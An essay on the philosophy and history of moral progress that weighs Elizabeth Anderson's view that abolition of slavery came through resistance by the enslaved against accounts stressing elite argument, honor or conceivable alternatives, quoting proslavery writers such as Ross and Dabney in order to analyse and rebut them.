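# Whether moral progress comes from the resistance of the oppressed or the reasoning of elites

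## What is the dispute, and why is abolition its test case?

Moral progress is a change for the better in a society's moral beliefs, norms or practices. Philosophers disagree over whether it comes from the reasoning of people such as philosophers, clergy and legislators, or from the resistance of those who suffered under the old rules. Both camps often turn to the abolition of slavery. For several thousand years people across most of the world kept slaves, and hardly anyone proposed ending the practice. Organised movements began to condemn it in the last quarter of the eighteenth century, and in 1888 Brazil became the last country in the Americas to abolish it. The puzzle is how such an old practice could lose its defenders and its legal standing there within about a century.

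John Newton, who wrote the hymn "Amazing Grace", captained slave ships in the middle of the eighteenth century and, though devout, had no scruples about it. He came to regard the trade with horror later, after abolitionists had begun to challenge it. The University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up* reports that Elizabeth Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, opens a lecture with Newton's story as an example of what she calls "the stunning transformation of moral consciousness".

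It is less clear what changed. Anderson (2014) said in *Interview by Simon Cushing* that three hundred years ago very few people thought slavery wrong, and society at large took it for granted. The historian Christopher Leslie Brown says in *Making Sense of Moral Change* that unease about slavery is old and common, and that most ethical and religious traditions have described slavery as in some way against nature. On his account, people who felt that unease also thought that this was how the world worked, and they carried on as usual. A theory of abolition therefore has to explain how people came to a new belief if Anderson is right, or why they finally acted on an old one if Brown is.

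### The terms

To call abolition moral progress is to say that a society is better after abolition than before, though it may still be very unjust. The Blog of the APA's *Vindicating Moral Progress?* (2021), an essay on the American Philosophical Association's website, distinguishes "narrow" moral progress, which involves a change in people's moral attitudes, from "wide" moral progress, which includes improvements such as falling child mortality that may not depend on any change in attitudes. Abolition involved attitudes as well as laws, so it interests philosophers who want to know whether societies can learn about morality. In *A method for moral progress* (2022), Philip Kitcher, a philosopher at Columbia University, defines progress as progress *from* a problem, which requires no known destination.

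Moral inquiry is how people work out what they owe one another. In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), Anderson described it as "a continuous exploration of what we can will together", meaning a search for principles that everyone living under them could accept. She concludes that this search is partly empirical, since no philosopher can find out alone what other people can accept.

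Anderson uses "contention" to mean challenging the rules in force, whether by argument, testimony, petition, lawsuit, protest, flight or revolt. Her examples in the same interview include small acts by enslaved people, such as walking off the plantation without a pass, breaking tools, or killing and roasting one of the owner's pigs. She reads each act as a declaration that they did not accept the regime. Her list also includes argument, so who challenged the rules is a separate question from how they did it, which complicates any simple contrast between the resistance of the oppressed and the reasoning of elites. Olaudah Equiano, a formerly enslaved man who published his autobiography in London in 1789, was reasoning and resisting at once, and the comfortable English families who signed petitions engaged in contention without being oppressed.

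Abolition is the legal ending of the slave trade or of slavery, and emancipation is the freeing of the people enslaved, though years could pass between the two.

### The events, 1775 to 1865

The first antislavery society met in Philadelphia in 1775. Most of its members were Quakers, a Protestant group hostile to violence and uneasy about wealth, though many Quakers had owned slaves. Three years earlier, in the case of James Somerset, the English judge Lord Mansfield had ruled that nobody could compel an enslaved person in Britain to return to the colonies. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* connects this decision with Granville Sharp's campaigning in the courts.

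In 1787 Sharp, the young Thomas Clarkson and a mostly Quaker group formed a committee in London, the Society for Effecting the Abolition of the Slave Trade. William Wilberforce put its case in Parliament. The members chose to attack the Atlantic slave trade and leave slavery in the colonies alone for the time being. They linked local societies, printed pamphlets and testimony, and between 1788 and 1792 organised petitions on a scale new to British politics. Brown points out that the trade was flourishing, not declining, when they began.

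The Haitian Revolution began in August 1791, when enslaved people in Saint-Domingue, France's richest colony, rose against their owners. French officials there declared an end to slavery in 1793, and the government in Paris extended the measure to its other colonies the next year. Napoleon later sent an army to regain control. The former slaves and their allies defeated it, and on 1 January 1804 they proclaimed the independent state of Haiti.

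The British Parliament passed its act against the slave trade in March 1807, and from 1 May no slave ship could legally sail from a British port, according to Boston University's announcement of a bicentenary conference. The act did not free people already enslaved in the colonies. Abolitionists expected slavery to die out gradually once the supply of captives stopped, but it did not. In Brown's account, fears of smuggling then prompted a plan to register the enslaved population. A campaign to make slavery milder followed, and when Caribbean owners would not cooperate, abolitionists demanded gradual and finally immediate emancipation.

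Just after Christmas 1831, tens of thousands of enslaved Jamaicans stopped work and rose in revolt. Their best-known leader was the Baptist deacon Samuel Sharpe. Troops and militia crushed the rebellion early in 1832. Parliament passed the emancipation act in August 1833, and it took effect a year later. The act granted the owners £20 million in compensation and bound most of the people it freed to work for their former owners as "apprentices", an arrangement that lasted until 1838.

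In the United States, emancipation came through civil war. Abraham Lincoln's proclamation of 1 January 1863 declared that people enslaved in the areas in rebellion were free, and the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery throughout the country in December 1865. About four million people were enslaved when the war began.

### Why philosophers use this case

A theory of moral progress needs at least one example that its critics will also accept, and abolition comes closest to being one. The Blog of the APA lists Dale Jamieson, Allen Buchanan, Russell Powell, Nigel Pleasants and Michael Huemer among the philosophers who think abolition was so plainly progress that the claim needs no argument. Julia Hermann says more cautiously that if moral progress exists, abolition is an instance of it. William MacAskill counts the eighteenth-century abolition campaign among the most important changes of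 values in history. HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023) pairs that judgment with one by the Victorian historian W. E. H. Lecky, who placed England's crusade against slavery among the "three or four perfectly virtuous pages" in the history of nations.

Abolition also involved both the oppressed and elites. Enslaved people fled, testified and revolted, while ministers, philosophers and members of Parliament argued about slavery, and much of what these elites said survives in print. Slavery ended through revolution in Haiti, a statute that compensated slaveholders in the British Caribbean, and war in the United States, so a theory drawn from one place can be tested against another.

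Brown thinks abolition was not inevitable and that slavery could have lasted well into the twentieth century if Britain, the strongest power of the nineteenth, had not used its diplomacy and navy against other countries' slave trades. He even says that no country abolished slavery independently of Britain's example or force. Haiti is a counterexample, since slavery ended there before Britain had outlawed even its own slave trade. If abolition was not inevitable, it matters a good deal who and what brought it about.

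### Four accounts of what happened

Agnes Tam observes in *Why Moral Reasoning is Insufficient for Moral Progress* that philosophers have long believed reasoning is the key to moral progress, because abstract principles and arguments expose the inconsistencies and falsehoods in existing practice. Tam disputes this view. The standard statement of it is Peter Singer's *The Expanding Circle* (1981). In Singer's view, evolution first disposed people to look after their relatives and their own group, and reasoning then led them to extend this concern, by choice, to more and more outsiders.

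Anderson doubts that the powerful can reason their way out of an injustice that benefits them. She argues that unaccountable power, or power over people who cannot hold you to account, biases the moral thinking of whoever has it. She thinks this bias was corrected largely through contention in which enslaved people took part.

Kitcher sees morality as a social technology that human beings invented to make up for their limited responsiveness to one another. He thinks abolition came more slowly and unsteadily than it needed to, and he proposes a method for doing better, which he calls democratic contractualism. Under this method, a moral change is justified if it would be endorsed in an ideal conversation among all those affected. In such a conversation, every perspective is represented, and the participants have the best available information and engage sympathetically with one another. Justice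 Everywhere's *A Conversation with Philip Kitcher about Moral Methodology and Moral Progress* adds that he means real people to use the method.

Kwame Anthony Appiah points out that the arguments against slavery were familiar long before slavery ended, so a new argument cannot have ended it. In *The Honor Code* (2010), he explains British abolition by a change in what people thought honorable. He briefly defined honor for Big Think as "an entitlement to respect that's governed by some code or other".

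### Cause, justification and method

These accounts address partly different questions, and much of the confusion in the debate comes from treating them as rival answers to the same one.

One question is what caused people to turn against slavery and legislatures to outlaw it. This is a historical question, and the evidence has to come from before or during the change, in the order of events, the wording of petitions and the calculations of ministers. A full answer will include causes that moral theories don't cover. Brown, for instance, thinks the quarrel between Britain and its American colonies turned slavery into a political issue, because each side found it useful to blame the other for it. Appiah's theory is primarily a theory of cause.

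What justifies the new belief is a separate question from what caused the change. Suppose the price of sugar had collapsed in 1800 and Parliament had abolished slavery because it was unprofitable. The enslaved would have been just as free, and slavery just as wrong, as in the actual history, but the way the change happened would have been no evidence that the new view was right. Conversely, a sound argument can justify a belief without persuading anyone.

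The question of justification is pressing because hardly anybody alive today reached the belief that slavery is wrong by thinking it through. As Nicholas Smyth (2020) stresses in *A genealogy of emancipatory values*, people inherit it from a long social history that they did not control. Aristotle's readers inherited the opposite belief in much the same way. Anderson (2013), in *The Social Epistemology of Morality*, therefore asks how we can know, "without begging the question in favor of our current beliefs", that the change was a case of learning. Judging the past by present convictions would make almost any lasting change look like progress to the people who came after it.

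Cause and justification are distinct, but they may be connected. Philosophers of science used to draw a sharp line between how a scientist arrives at a hypothesis and what supports it. A chemist may dream of a molecule's structure and still have to test it. Smyth reports that most epistemologists, the philosophers who study knowledge, no longer think the line is absolute, because the process that produced a belief can be evidence of how far to trust it. Anderson relies on this connection in *Pragmatism and Moral Progress* (2023), where she argues that when a process of learning or discovery brings about a social change, we have reason to believe the outcome is progress. Her history of abolition is therefore meant both to explain the change and to help vindicate it, and an error in the history would weaken both. Her earlier paper *The Quest for Free Labor* (2014) treats the labor systems that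 followed slavery in Haiti, Jamaica and the United States as practical tests of moral principles. The results of those tests can be evidence about whether abolition was right, though they came too late to have caused it.

The dispute is also about what people should do about the next injustice. Kitcher wants to make moral progress "more systematic and secure, less chancy and less bloody", and he studies how past changes came about in order to improve on them. The fact that nobody held his ideal conversation in 1787 doesn't refute a proposal about how to proceed from now on, although the history may still show whether anything like it could work. A method that worked in the past also isn't necessarily one to recommend. War ended slavery in the United States, but few people would prescribe war as a way of settling moral disagreements. Appiah does draw advice from past causes. According to Troy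 Jollimore's review of *The Honor Code* in the Barnes & Noble Review, Appiah proposes that opponents of "honor killing" in Pakistan, the murder of women accused of sexual misconduct, should work to make the practice shameful, and he expects more from that than from moral argument alone.

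## What did moral argument achieve against slavery, and where did it fail?

Anderson's distrust of moral reasoning by the powerful rests largely on the period before the American Civil War, when white abolitionists used much the same methods that moral philosophers use now, but most slaveholders went on believing that slavery was right. Anderson (2015), in *Moral bias and corrective practices*, examines these methods: arguing from abstract principles, imagining oneself in the slave's place, and reflective equilibrium, which means adjusting general principles and particular judgments until they fit together. She concludes that they did little to correct the bias of people who held power over slaves.

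Slavery's defenders left plenty of material for judging what moral argument achieved. Many were ministers or professors who knew the abolitionists' arguments well and answered them in print.

### The Golden Rule

In the Gospel of Matthew, Jesus tells his followers to do to others whatever they would want others to do to them. Francis Wayland, a Baptist minister who led Brown University for many years, thought this settled the matter. Albert Taylor Bledsoe, who taught mathematics at the University of Virginia, quotes him in *Liberty and Slavery*, a defence of slavery from 1856. If people obeyed the precept, Wayland wrote, slavery "could not in fact exist for a single instant". His argument runs like this:

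1. You should treat other people as you would want them to treat you if you were in their position.
2. If you were a slave, you would want your owner to free you.
3. So if you own slaves, you should free them.

Frederick Ross, a Presbyterian minister in Alabama, called the Golden Rule the strongest argument against slaveholding. He conceded that if he could not answer it completely, masters would have to give their slaves liberty and equality. His answer, in *Slavery Ordained of God* (1857), was an open letter to Albert Barnes, a Philadelphia minister who had published a commentary on the verse. Ross complained that Barnes had left out the word "ought". On Ross's reading, you must do for others what you *ought* to want in their place, which may differ from what you would want. He imagined an American Indian warrior, drawn as a crude caricature, who is torturing a prisoner and tells a missionary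 that he already keeps the rule, because in the prisoner's place he would expect the same treatment and would sing his death song. Ross used the example to argue that if the rule covers whatever people happen to want, it permits any cruelty they would accept for themselves.

Robert Dabney, a Virginia theologian who had served in the Confederate army, gave the same reply after the war in *A Defence of Virginia* (1867). He pointed out that a child wants to escape discipline and a murderer on the gallows wants to go free. If their wishes were decisive, no parent could punish and no judge could pass sentence. Immanuel Kant had made the point about judges in 1785, though he was not defending slavery. Dabney then argued that a slave who imagined being the master would want to keep his slaves, so by the abolitionists' reading of the golden rule, he was morally bound to refuse his own freedom. Dabney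 concluded that only desires we would be "morally entitled to have" count.

With this change, the abolitionist has to say that you should treat others as you would be *entitled* to be treated in their position, and that if you were a slave you would be entitled to freedom. Ross and Dabney accept the revised rule. They don't deny that slaves want to be free, which Dabney thought only natural, but they deny that slaves are entitled to freedom. The two sides had disagreed about that entitlement from the start, so the Golden Rule could not settle the dispute. Dabney himself said that anyone citing the rule in favor of emancipation first had to show that the master's title was unrighteous.

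Dabney was right that, logically, a wish does not establish a right without a further premise, such as the natural equality of human beings. But his reply needs a further premise too. We override a child's wishes because children lack judgment, and a murderer's because of the murder. To discount four million people's wish for freedom, defenders of slavery needed a comparable fact about them. Ross argued that God had made human beings unequal and that emancipation would bring ruin, as he thought it had in Jamaica. Dabney wrote of a class of people "incapable of freedom". He added that Moses had taught love of one's neighbor and also permitted slavery, so the two must be compatible. Anderson's diagnosis of bias is plausible here. The reasoning was competent, but it started from convenient beliefs about the enslaved, and the people who held those beliefs did not have to answer to the enslaved.

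The abolitionists gained something from the exchange, since their opponents had to state that their whole defence depended on slavery being right. Dabney even accepted that there is a "higher law" above constitutions. If slavery was wrong in itself, he wrote, federal officers should have resigned rather than return fugitive slaves to their owners. He regretted that Southern politicians had relied on states' rights instead of defending slavery as righteous. The disagreement had narrowed a good deal by then, but it was no closer to ending.

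Books like these are limited evidence about slaveholders in general. Their writers had taken a public position, and someone who has done that can nearly always find a reply to an objection. The books don't show how many quieter owners found the Golden Rule troubling. Ross himself told a church assembly in 1853 that he had freed slaves who would by then have been worth more than $20,000.

### Imagining yourself in the slave's place

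Anderson gives imagination limited weight as a way around this impasse, although two people can picture a whipping without first agreeing on a principle. In her interview with the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she describes much of what philosophers do with imaginary cases as "simulated deliberation", in which we picture doing something and what would follow, then notice how we respond. Real deliberation often goes wrong and leaves people regretting their choices, even when the stakes are high and they have all the information they could get, so she thinks we should trust the simulated kind less.

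An owner who imagined being a slave supplied the details himself. Ross told masters to put themselves in the slave's place and then do whatever a slave *ought* to expect, so they would get out of the exercise only what they already believed. Anderson says slaveholders wrote "endless volumes" claiming that slaves were happier than Northern wage workers, whose employers could dismiss them in a recession. An owner who believed this would have pictured a slave's life as secure.

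In 1781, the French mathematician and philosopher Nicolas de Condorcet saw that planters judged their slaves' welfare by their own opinion alone. As Bergès explains in *Slavery, the French Revolution and Condorcet's Childhood Argument*, he compared them to horse owners who cut their horses with spurs, tear their mouths with bridles and finally sell them for meat, yet believe they treat them well because only the owner's opinion counts. The obvious remedy was to ask the slaves, but Condorcet did not ask them either.

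### Reflective equilibrium

A slaveholder who believes that all people are equal before God may notice the contradiction. Reflective equilibrium, the method of revising one's beliefs until they are consistent, is supposed to expose such conflicts and prompt a revision, but it does not determine which belief to revise. Anderson argues that the method did not clearly favor the abolitionists, because white abolitionists and slaveholders shared too many starting points, including the authority of the Bible, respect for hierarchy and a belief that black people were inferior. Someone who started from these beliefs could reach a consistent set without giving up slavery.

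Ross held that God had placed wives, children and servants under the same law of obedience. He reasoned that if wanting liberty was enough to release a slave, it was also enough to release a wife. He imagined Moses rebuking Lucy Stone, a women's rights campaigner who had publicly protested against the marriage laws when she married. Ross expected his readers to find a wife's right to leave absurd and to reject the antislavery argument along with it. But a reader who already supported women's rights could accept his comparison and reject both kinds of subjection.

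Something similar happened in France in May 1791, when the National Assembly accepted a statement on the colonies presented by Pierre Samuel Dupont de Nemours. It described enslaved workers as being in "a state of prolonged minority", like children who needed the government of a family, with the master as father. Bergès shows that this was an argument for permanent slavery, since nobody expected them to grow up. Ten years earlier, Condorcet had accepted that slavery left its victims in a childlike condition, but he thought they could recover, and so he argued for freeing them later.

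Defenders of reflective equilibrium can reply that the method, done properly, takes in all the available evidence, and that false beliefs are harder to maintain than true ones in open debate. That may be true in the long run. But owners who said that slaves could not cope with freedom also prevented most of them from trying it, and tended to explain away those who had succeeded, so the belief could survive for a long time.

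### Condorcet's timetable

Condorcet is a more revealing case than Ross or Dabney because he had the right principles. He helped found the Société des Amis des Noirs, the French abolitionist society, and his *Réflexions sur l'esclavage des nègres* (1781) condemned slaveholders as criminals. Bergès reports that Condorcet thought they deserved no compensation. He held that nobody could acquire rights over another person, even if that person agreed, and that nature had given black people the same reason and virtues as white people.

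Condorcet nevertheless proposed to free slaves very slowly. Children born after his law passed would be free at thirty-five, and those under fifteen when it passed would be free at forty. Anyone older would wait until fifty, and then choose between staying with the master and entering an establishment that would feed them. Assuming that slaves lived to sixty-five, Condorcet calculated that nobody would be left in lifelong slavery after fifty years. Bergès doubts that many would have lived to be free, given the conditions on the plantations, above all in Saint-Domingue.

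Anderson compares Condorcet's position on slavery with his position on women. He demanded that women get the vote and every other equal right immediately, because men were violating their rights. He acknowledged that slavery was also a grievous violation of rights, yet he was willing to let it continue for decades. She infers that "there's a bias there in his calculation", because he would not accept any further subjection of white women but could accept a great deal more of it for black slaves. If she is right, a better principle would not have helped Condorcet, because his mistake was in how he applied the one he had.

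Another explanation is that Condorcet expected different consequences in the two cases. The presenter of the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview says that he feared for the economy and the slaveholders' fortunes, but that is hard to reconcile with his refusal to compensate them. Bergès, working from the 1781 text, finds that he feared slavery had damaged people so badly that, once freed, they might harm themselves or take revenge. He also expected freedom to leave them destitute, because their homes, clothes and tools belonged to their masters. And he feared that if children were free from birth, planters would have no use for them and might beat pregnant women until they miscarried. Giving Frenchwomen the vote carried no comparable dangers. Condorcet also published his essay on women's citizenship in 1790, when revolutionaries were deciding who would count as a citizen, so an immediate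 demand made more political sense than it would have nine years earlier.

These fears explain why Condorcet treated the cases differently, but they don't justify his timetable. If freed people would have no tools, the state could give them some. If planters would attack pregnant women to prevent the birth of free children, the law could free the mothers too. Bergès says Condorcet did not consider this option. A baby born after the law passed had not yet been harmed by slavery, but would be during thirty-five years on a plantation. Most Frenchwomen had also had little schooling, and Condorcet did not make them wait until they had caught up.

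So Anderson's inference holds up fairly well, although Bergès suspects class prejudice as well as racial prejudice. Condorcet had an excellent education, and he underrated people who had none. He told slaves in his preface that they would never know his book, and he wrote that they were generally "very stupid", for which he blamed their masters. Bergès finds that he based this judgment of their intelligence on little except speculation.

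Condorcet was not unusual. The Acton Institute's *Heroes and Monsters* quotes Wilberforce, in the year Parliament abolished the slave trade, describing slaves as "as yet incapable" of enjoying freedom. Anderson notes that most Latin American countries also chose gradual emancipation, partly to win the owners' cooperation. A legislator who needed votes might accept that bargain without any bias against slaves. Condorcet is harder to excuse, since he was writing a treatise and had no votes to win. In her lecture on free labor, Anderson finds that after emancipation, freed people helped shape the new labor systems and won more freedom than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them.

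But Elizabeth Heyrick, an English pamphleteer, also used argument to expose the mistake. In 1824 she attacked the idea of keeping people enslaved until they were fit for liberty. She wrote that one might as well keep a gasping patient in a pest house, a hospital for infectious diseases, until the patient was able to enjoy fresh air. Heyrick had never been enslaved, and she needed no new facts to make this argument. Condorcet could have made it against his own position in 1781. Her readers, however, knew something his could not, which was that the people of Haiti had freed themselves and founded a state.

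### The people whom argument did persuade

The historian David Brion Davis, writing in The New York Review of Books, argues that moral arguments led to the first antislavery societies. Against Appiah, he says this took so long because few people had heard those arguments before. Aristotle, Augustine and Aquinas had all accepted slavery, and John Locke defended it in the New World. Francis Hutcheson and Montesquieu attacked it in the eighteenth century, but antislavery writing reached large numbers of British, French and American readers only towards the end of that century. If Davis is right, we can learn little from earlier centuries about whether such arguments can work, because hardly anyone was making them in public.

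Dabney noticed the same timing but drew the opposite conclusion. He asked why, if slaveholding was a sin, Christians had missed it for nearly eighteen hundred years. He blamed the idea on the agitators of revolutionary France and a few "erratic" preachers such as John Wesley, the founder of Methodism. He meant this as an insult, but it is also testimony from an enemy of abolition that the movement grew through the spread of ideas.

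When Brown wrote his book on British abolition, he was skeptical that new moral ideas had made much difference. He now thinks that the Enlightenment, evangelical Christianity and a greater attention to feeling had a notable effect, because they deepened an existing dislike of slavery. He says the campaign against the slave trade concentrated on "making visible what everybody knew but didn't want to think about". On that description, the pamphlets often made the trade harder to ignore for readers who already half agreed, rather than giving them a new moral premise.

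Financial self-interest does not explain why people joined the abolitionist cause. In another essay for The New York Review of Books, Davis describes New World slavery as productive and profitable, and abolition as generally contrary to economic self-interest. Moral conviction may have motivated abolitionists, but this evidence doesn't prove it. Davis warns that historians have no empirical way to establish what moved the leading figures in British abolition.

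The Quakers are evidence against the view that argument never moves slaveholders. Davis reports that they remained deeply involved in owning and trading slaves until 1758–1761, when they resolved to purge their society of both. John Woolman and other reformers had spent years appealing to the consciences of fellow Quakers who owned slaves. However, a Quaker who ignored such appeals risked his standing in a close religious community, while a planter could ignore a pamphlet from Boston without risk. The reformers had some power to hold owners to account, which Anderson thinks argument alone lacks and contention can add. But the owners answered to other free Quakers, not to their slaves.

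Anderson can accept most of this. Her claim is about people whose power protects them from criticism, and almost none of the British public had slaves to command. But this means her evidence supports only the conclusion that moral argument works poorly on people who have power over the victims and don't have to answer to them.

### Bias, or no alternative in sight?

The philosopher Nigel Pleasants thinks slavery was plainly wrong, but he rejects the usual story in which people finally saw its wickedness and were moved to act. He thinks that story fits neither the facts nor what we need to explain. On his account, people remained complicit because practical barriers made it hard to imagine doing without slavery, not because they didn't know it was wrong. Someone in 1650 might have thought slavery was cruel in the way that war and plague are cruel, and had no more idea of abolishing it than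 of abolishing them.

Anderson's biased slaveholder has a distorted view of what is right, while the person Pleasants describes may judge slavery quite accurately but do nothing because change seems impossible. In Anderson's view, the powerful therefore need people who can challenge them and disrupt their routine, whereas for Pleasants they need to see a society that prospers without slaves. The philosopher Michele Moody-Adams suggests instead that people have a motive to stay ignorant and so are to blame for their ignorance. Pleasants thinks that their ignorance was often genuine and largely excusable.

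Historians could separate bias from a failure to conceive of alternatives by studying people who could see an alternative. If Pleasants is right, their defence of slavery should weaken as free labor succeeds nearby, but if Anderson is right, those who hold power over slaves should find new reasons to keep it. Historians could also compare people who knew the same facts but differed in power, such as planters and their neighbors who owned no slaves. Private letters and diaries would be better evidence than published books, because an owner who wrote to his brother that slavery was wrong but unavoidable would fit Pleasants's account, and one who privately thought it right would fit Anderson's.

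The published defences of American slavery support Anderson's view. The Northern states had ended slavery or were phasing it out by the early nineteenth century, so Southerners had free labor next door, but their leading politicians did not soften. In 1837 Senator John C. Calhoun of South Carolina called slavery a positive good, whereas an earlier generation had more often called it a necessary evil. After Britain freed the slaves of Jamaica, Ross took the island's troubles as proof that emancipation was a mistake.

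Ross could also conceive of an America without slavery. He told the church assembly in 1853 that God never meant it to be permanent, and he read out an invented newspaper notice dated a hundred years later, in which Chinese immigrants had settled in South Carolina and black Americans had left for Africa. But he would not accept black people living beside him as equals. Dabney could conceive of it too, since he published his book two years after slavery ended. He described slavery as a social order "totally overthrown, and never to be restored here", and he still thought it had been righteous. He no longer had slaves to lose, so if bias explains his view, it must have come from something wider than property, such as loyalty to his state or a belief in white superiority.

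Pleasants has the better explanation for people who never owned slaves. Power over slaves can't have distorted the judgment of the many Europeans who had none and still accepted slavery. Davis says that philosophers kept treating slavery as a necessary part of an imperfect world even after it had died out in Western Europe. Pleasants's account may also fit the English families who signed petitions in 1788. Many of them probably disliked the slave trade before anyone asked for their signatures, and the London committee gave them a specific measure that Parliament could pass.

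## How could resistance by the enslaved correct moral error?

If slaveholders had a reply to every argument, then something other than argument had to reach them. Anderson thinks that enslaved people supplied it by resisting. Her account has six steps:

1. People who hold power over others without having to answer to them come to confuse what they want with what is right.
2. People who share this privilege confirm one another's opinions, and the error becomes the belief of a whole group.
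3. Argument does not dislodge the belief, because the powerful can ignore it at no cost.
4. Disruption, such as flight, strikes or revolt, ends this impunity.
5. When the oppressed make their claims in person, the powerful then have to answer them.
6. The actions of the oppressed also supply evidence that argument can't, for instance about whether they are content and what they are capable of.

### Why refusal counts as evidence

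A fugitive's escape shows that he wanted to leave. It bears on justice only because of Anderson's contractualist premise that moral principles are those people can will together. In *A Epistemologia da Justiça*, the Portuguese translation of a 2020 paper, Anderson (2024) uses this premise to test for injustice. People do not freely accept an institution held in place by force, and they can't accept one they know depends on falsehoods. So a regime is unjust if it rests on coercion or deception and would lose its support without them.

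An investigator can ask why people comply with a rule, and watch what they do when the force behind it weakens, without first settling the fundamental principles of morality. The number of people who resist also matters. Anderson told the Prindle Institute for Ethics that one or two people who dislike slavery don't show that it is wrong, but that hundreds of thousands who organize against it are very strong evidence that people cannot will it together.

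A slaveholder could reject the premise. If God had ordained slavery, as Ross believed, the slaves' consent did not matter. Anderson sets aside the purely biblical arguments as a stalemate and examines the rest of the proslavery case, which consisted largely of factual claims. Slavery's defenders wrote that slaves lived better than free workers, that black people were naturally suited to slavery, and that emancipation would bring famine and race war. William Harper, a South Carolina politician, insisted that slaves submitted cheerfully. He would have had little reason to say this if he thought their attitude to slavery was irrelevant.

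### How power produces a shared error

Anderson takes her psychology of power from the American philosopher John Dewey. As Tam reconstructs it, people who can enforce their demands find it very hard to tell what they want from what is right. Because others obey them whether or not their demands are fair, they seldom hear the complaints from which they could learn the difference. When morality conflicts with their desires, they distort the principle or the facts, often without noticing.

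In her later paper, Anderson argues that the distortion is mostly in what people believe about the facts. She draws on the legal scholar Dan Kahan, who finds that Americans weigh evidence about guns or the climate in ways that protect their own group's standing. Slaveholders did much the same when they collected statistics on unemployment and poverty in the North and in England. Anderson suspects that they cared more about defending their honor against Northern capitalists than about showing that slaves did well.

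Thomas Jefferson doesn't fit the simplest version of this theory well. He owned hundreds of slaves, but he saw that slavery was unjust. He even rejected the charge that black people were natural thieves, arguing that people whom the law forbids to own property have no duty to respect other people's. But he insisted that freed slaves would have to leave the country at once, because otherwise they would try to massacre the whites. Power seems to have distorted his prediction of what would happen after emancipation, which gave him a reason to delay acting on a principle he accepted.

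A belief like this is harder to change when a whole group holds it, because each member expects the others to go along. Anderson notes that someone can disagree in private and still take part in the practices that sustain the belief. In the South, post offices censored antislavery tracts, and people who voiced doubts risked being tarred and feathered.

The censorship suggests that slaveholders did not trust their case to survive open debate. It also makes it hard to know how many white Southerners believed that case. Tam objects that people may follow an unjust norm simply because their group expects it, without making any moral mistake. He also thinks Anderson is too quick to treat conformity as a kind of self-interest. Anderson does argue that public protest can show silent dissenters how numerous they are, after which support for a regime may collapse quickly. But people who speak up for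 this reason have gained courage without changing their moral beliefs.

### Why disruption comes before persuasion

In the Prindle Institute for Ethics interview, Anderson says that "talk is cheap" and that white officials in the segregated South of the 1960s would gladly let people talk forever. In a passage that Tam quotes, she says that the powerful "won't really listen to reason" while they can still routinely enforce their desires. Enslaved people in the French Caribbean and the American South disrupted that enforcement by escaping, breaking tools and fighting back against violent owners. Anderson credits this unrest with forcing the authorities to notice the owners' abuses. The authorities responded by granting slaves certain rights, such as free Saturday afternoons and a procedure for formal complaints.

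She also thinks that a claim made in person is hard to ignore. In Anderson's account, respect begins in childhood, when an adult interrupts a child absorbed in some activity and demands attention for someone the child has neglected. The German word for respect, *Achtung*, is also shouted as a warning. Adults can learn to respond in this way to anyone who makes a claim on them. A slave who refused an order was making such a claim, and the owner could not ignore it as he could a pamphlet.

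A slaveholder could also respond to resistance with force, though. In August 1831 Nat Turner led a revolt in Virginia in which the rebels killed at least fifty-five white people. The following January the state's legislators openly debated whether to end slavery, and a motion in favor of acting lost by 73 votes to 58. They then banned black people from preaching. Thomas Dew, a professor at the College of William & Mary, responded to the debate by writing one of the most influential defences of slavery.

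Turner's revolt made slaveholders reconsider slavery, which years of pamphlets had failed to do, but it also left them with harsher laws and a better defence of slavery. Anderson can reply that the revolt did not meet her condition because it did not end the owners' power. That is fair, but it leaves open how much disruption is enough. Without an independent measure, a defender of the theory could explain away any failed revolt as too small.

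### Flight

James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, argued in 1858 that every civilization needs a class of people to do its menial work. He said the South had found a race suited to this role, whose members were happy, content and without aspirations. Anderson answers that a continuous stream of slaves escaped to the North, while no stream of free workers went south asking to be enslaved. She calls this "incredibly powerful evidence" against the idea that slaves were better off.

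The workers whom Hammond pitied could also speak for themselves. Abraham Lincoln, who had been a hired laborer twenty-five years earlier, did so in a private note (Teaching American History, *Fragment on Free Labor*). "How little they know, whereof they speak!" he wrote of Southerners who thought their slaves better off than hired laborers. His claim that the North had no permanent class of such workers was too rosy, but unlike the slaveholders, he knew the life he was describing.

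Flight is better evidence than an opinion because fugitives risked so much, but few of them succeeded. The 1850 federal census counted 1,011 escapes in the previous year, and the 1860 census counted 803. Nearly four million people were enslaved in 1860, so a slaveholder could have pointed out that almost everyone stayed.

The Civil War helps show why enslaved people stayed. Before the war, a fugitive from Mississippi had to evade patrols and dogs for hundreds of miles and usually left a family behind. When the Union army arrived, freedom was sometimes within a day's walk, and historians estimate that about half a million people reached its lines. Contented people would have had little reason to leave just because an army was camped nearby. Compliance fell as coercion weakened, which is the pattern to look for under Anderson's test.

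Her remark about free workers needs one qualification. In the 1850s a small number of free black people already living in the South petitioned to become slaves. The historian Emily West found that many of them faced expulsion from their state, and that leaving would have separated them from enslaved spouses or children. Their petitions are therefore weak evidence in favor of slavery. Anderson describes a similar misuse of testimony in the civil rights era, when white officials in North Carolina collected statements from black residents who said they were happy with segregation but would have lost their jobs for saying otherwise. She also cites the historian James Oakes, who read the large literature slaveholders wrote on managing slaves and found that nobody in it could name a slave who had been genuinely convinced by an argument for slavery.

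### From pity to equal rights

Fugitives and free black Northerners also changed what the antislavery movement asked for. According to Tam, Anderson argues that white abolitionists tended to think slavery was wrong because of its cruelty and deprivation, and concluded that whites owed slaves sympathy and protection. Black abolitionists replied that they were owed freedom, dignity, and full political and legal rights. The difference mattered in practice, because a kind master or a slow emancipation under white supervision would solve the problem if it were only cruelty, but not if the wrong lies in one person being subject to another.

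Many other antislavery writers shared Condorcet's pitying view that slavery damaged people's minds. Julia Jorati (2024) explains in *The Effects of Slavery on Enslaved People and Eighteenth-Century Antislavery Arguments* that many used this idea to refute the racist claim that black people were inferior by nature, but some, like Condorcet, used it to oppose immediate abolition.

Frederick Douglass, who escaped from Maryland in 1838 and became the best-known black abolitionist, met a mild form of this attitude among his allies. In his second autobiography, he recalled that a white colleague on the lecture circuit told him to supply the facts and leave the philosophy to others, but he soon supplied both. In 1865 he told the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society that he asked for "not benevolence, not pity, not sympathy, but simply justice".

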